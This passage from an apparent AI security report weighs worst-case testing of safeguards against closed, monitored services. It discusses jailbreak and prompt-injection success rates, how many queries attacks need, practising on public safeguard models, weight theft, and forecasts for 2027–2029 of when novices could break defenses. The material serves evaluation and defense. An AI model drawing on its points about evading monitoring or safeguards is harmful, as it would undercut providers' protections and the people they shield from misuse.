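The provider of a closed service has strong reasons to reject a pass-or-fail worst-case test. The test assumes the attacker has the model's weights, though nobody is known to have stolen weights from a frontier company, and it leaves out the provider's ability to notice and respond to attacks. Most importantly, it can't measure progress. If any working attack counts as a failure, the system that UK AISI broke in 10 minutes and the one that took more than 7 hours both fail, and a company that invests heavily in safeguards would get the same result as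 one that does nothing.

Large numbers of attempts are also less useful against a live service. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. That many attempts could suit someone privately searching public code for flaws. They think it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on another company's network. An attacker faces much the same problem with a provider that watches for repeated jailbreaks.

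Newer models may also resist tailored injections better than the record of broken defenses suggests. In *AgentDyn*, adapting attacks by hand raised their success rate over the best ready-made attack by only 1.7 percentage points on GPT-5-mini, 0.6 on GPT-5.1 and 2.1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the best attacks that outsiders can build achieve so little, a defense designed for an all-knowing attacker may hurt customers more by blocking their work than it helps them by preventing losses.

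Parts of this case are weaker than they look. The attacks in *AgentDyn* were a modest effort, and stronger searches have done far better on related models. Monitoring works best when an attack needs many queries, but successful injections have often needed fewer than 50. A provider's claim that its secrets are safe is also hard to verify from outside. In October 2026, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against weight theft. The delay shows that the company takes theft seriously but wasn't satisfied with the protection it had.

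The argument about progress is still sound, so providers should report how much time, money and access an attacker needed, along with the final success rate. A bank that can refund its customers could reasonably use the resources an attack requires as its main standard. A service that could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack also has to plan for the expert who is willing to spend seven hours, because one such person may be enough.

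### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates, as of December 2026, of when the worst-case standard will be realistic for typical systems of each kind. The standard counts as realistic if people without expert training, using tools anyone can obtain, succeed at least half as often as the best known full-knowledge attack.

| System | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
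|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run by the attacker | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Detector inside an app | 35% | 55% | 70% |
| Closed service with a public safeguard model | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Closed, monitored service with a private safeguard model | 5% | 10% | 15% |

The figures for open-weight models fall slightly because developers may find ways to make retraining harder. The figures for detectors rise quickly because attackers can practice in private and often get a clear signal of success, which suits an agent. Attackers can practice on a public safeguard model in the same way, but the closed model behind it remains an obstacle.

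The last row refers to jailbreaks of the best-defended services. For prompt injection against agents on closed models, the figure for 2029 would be about 35%, because these attacks need few queries and attackers can often practice on their own accounts. This estimate excludes agents that strictly limit their own actions.

Several observations would change these forecasts:

| Observation | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2029 | Effect on the forecasts |
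|---|---|---|---|
| In a published test, an agent on an open-weight model breaks more than half of the real defenses in AutoAdvExBench | 50% | 75% | Raises detectors and public safeguard models by about 10 points |
| A company or government confirms the theft of a frontier model's weights | 10% | 30% | Raises closed services by a few points if the thief keeps the weights |
| A controlled trial finds that agents don't help novices break defended models | 5% | 15% | Lowers detectors and public safeguard models by about 15 points |
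| A major provider replaces its public safeguard models with private ones | 25% | 50% | Moves that provider's products to the last row |

The AutoAdvExBench result depends mainly on whether anyone runs the test and publishes it. Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses in 2025, and open models have since become much better at programming. If someone ran a well-designed agent on the best open model in 2027, it would have about an 85% chance of breaking more than half of those defenses.

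A confirmed theft would matter far more if the weights spread, because anyone could then run the stolen model without the provider's filters. For misuse, the model would then belong in the first row. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to obtain their weights, according to Alper. If the companies answer in full and report no successful attempts, the 30% should fall, though only a little, since a careful thief may leave no trace.
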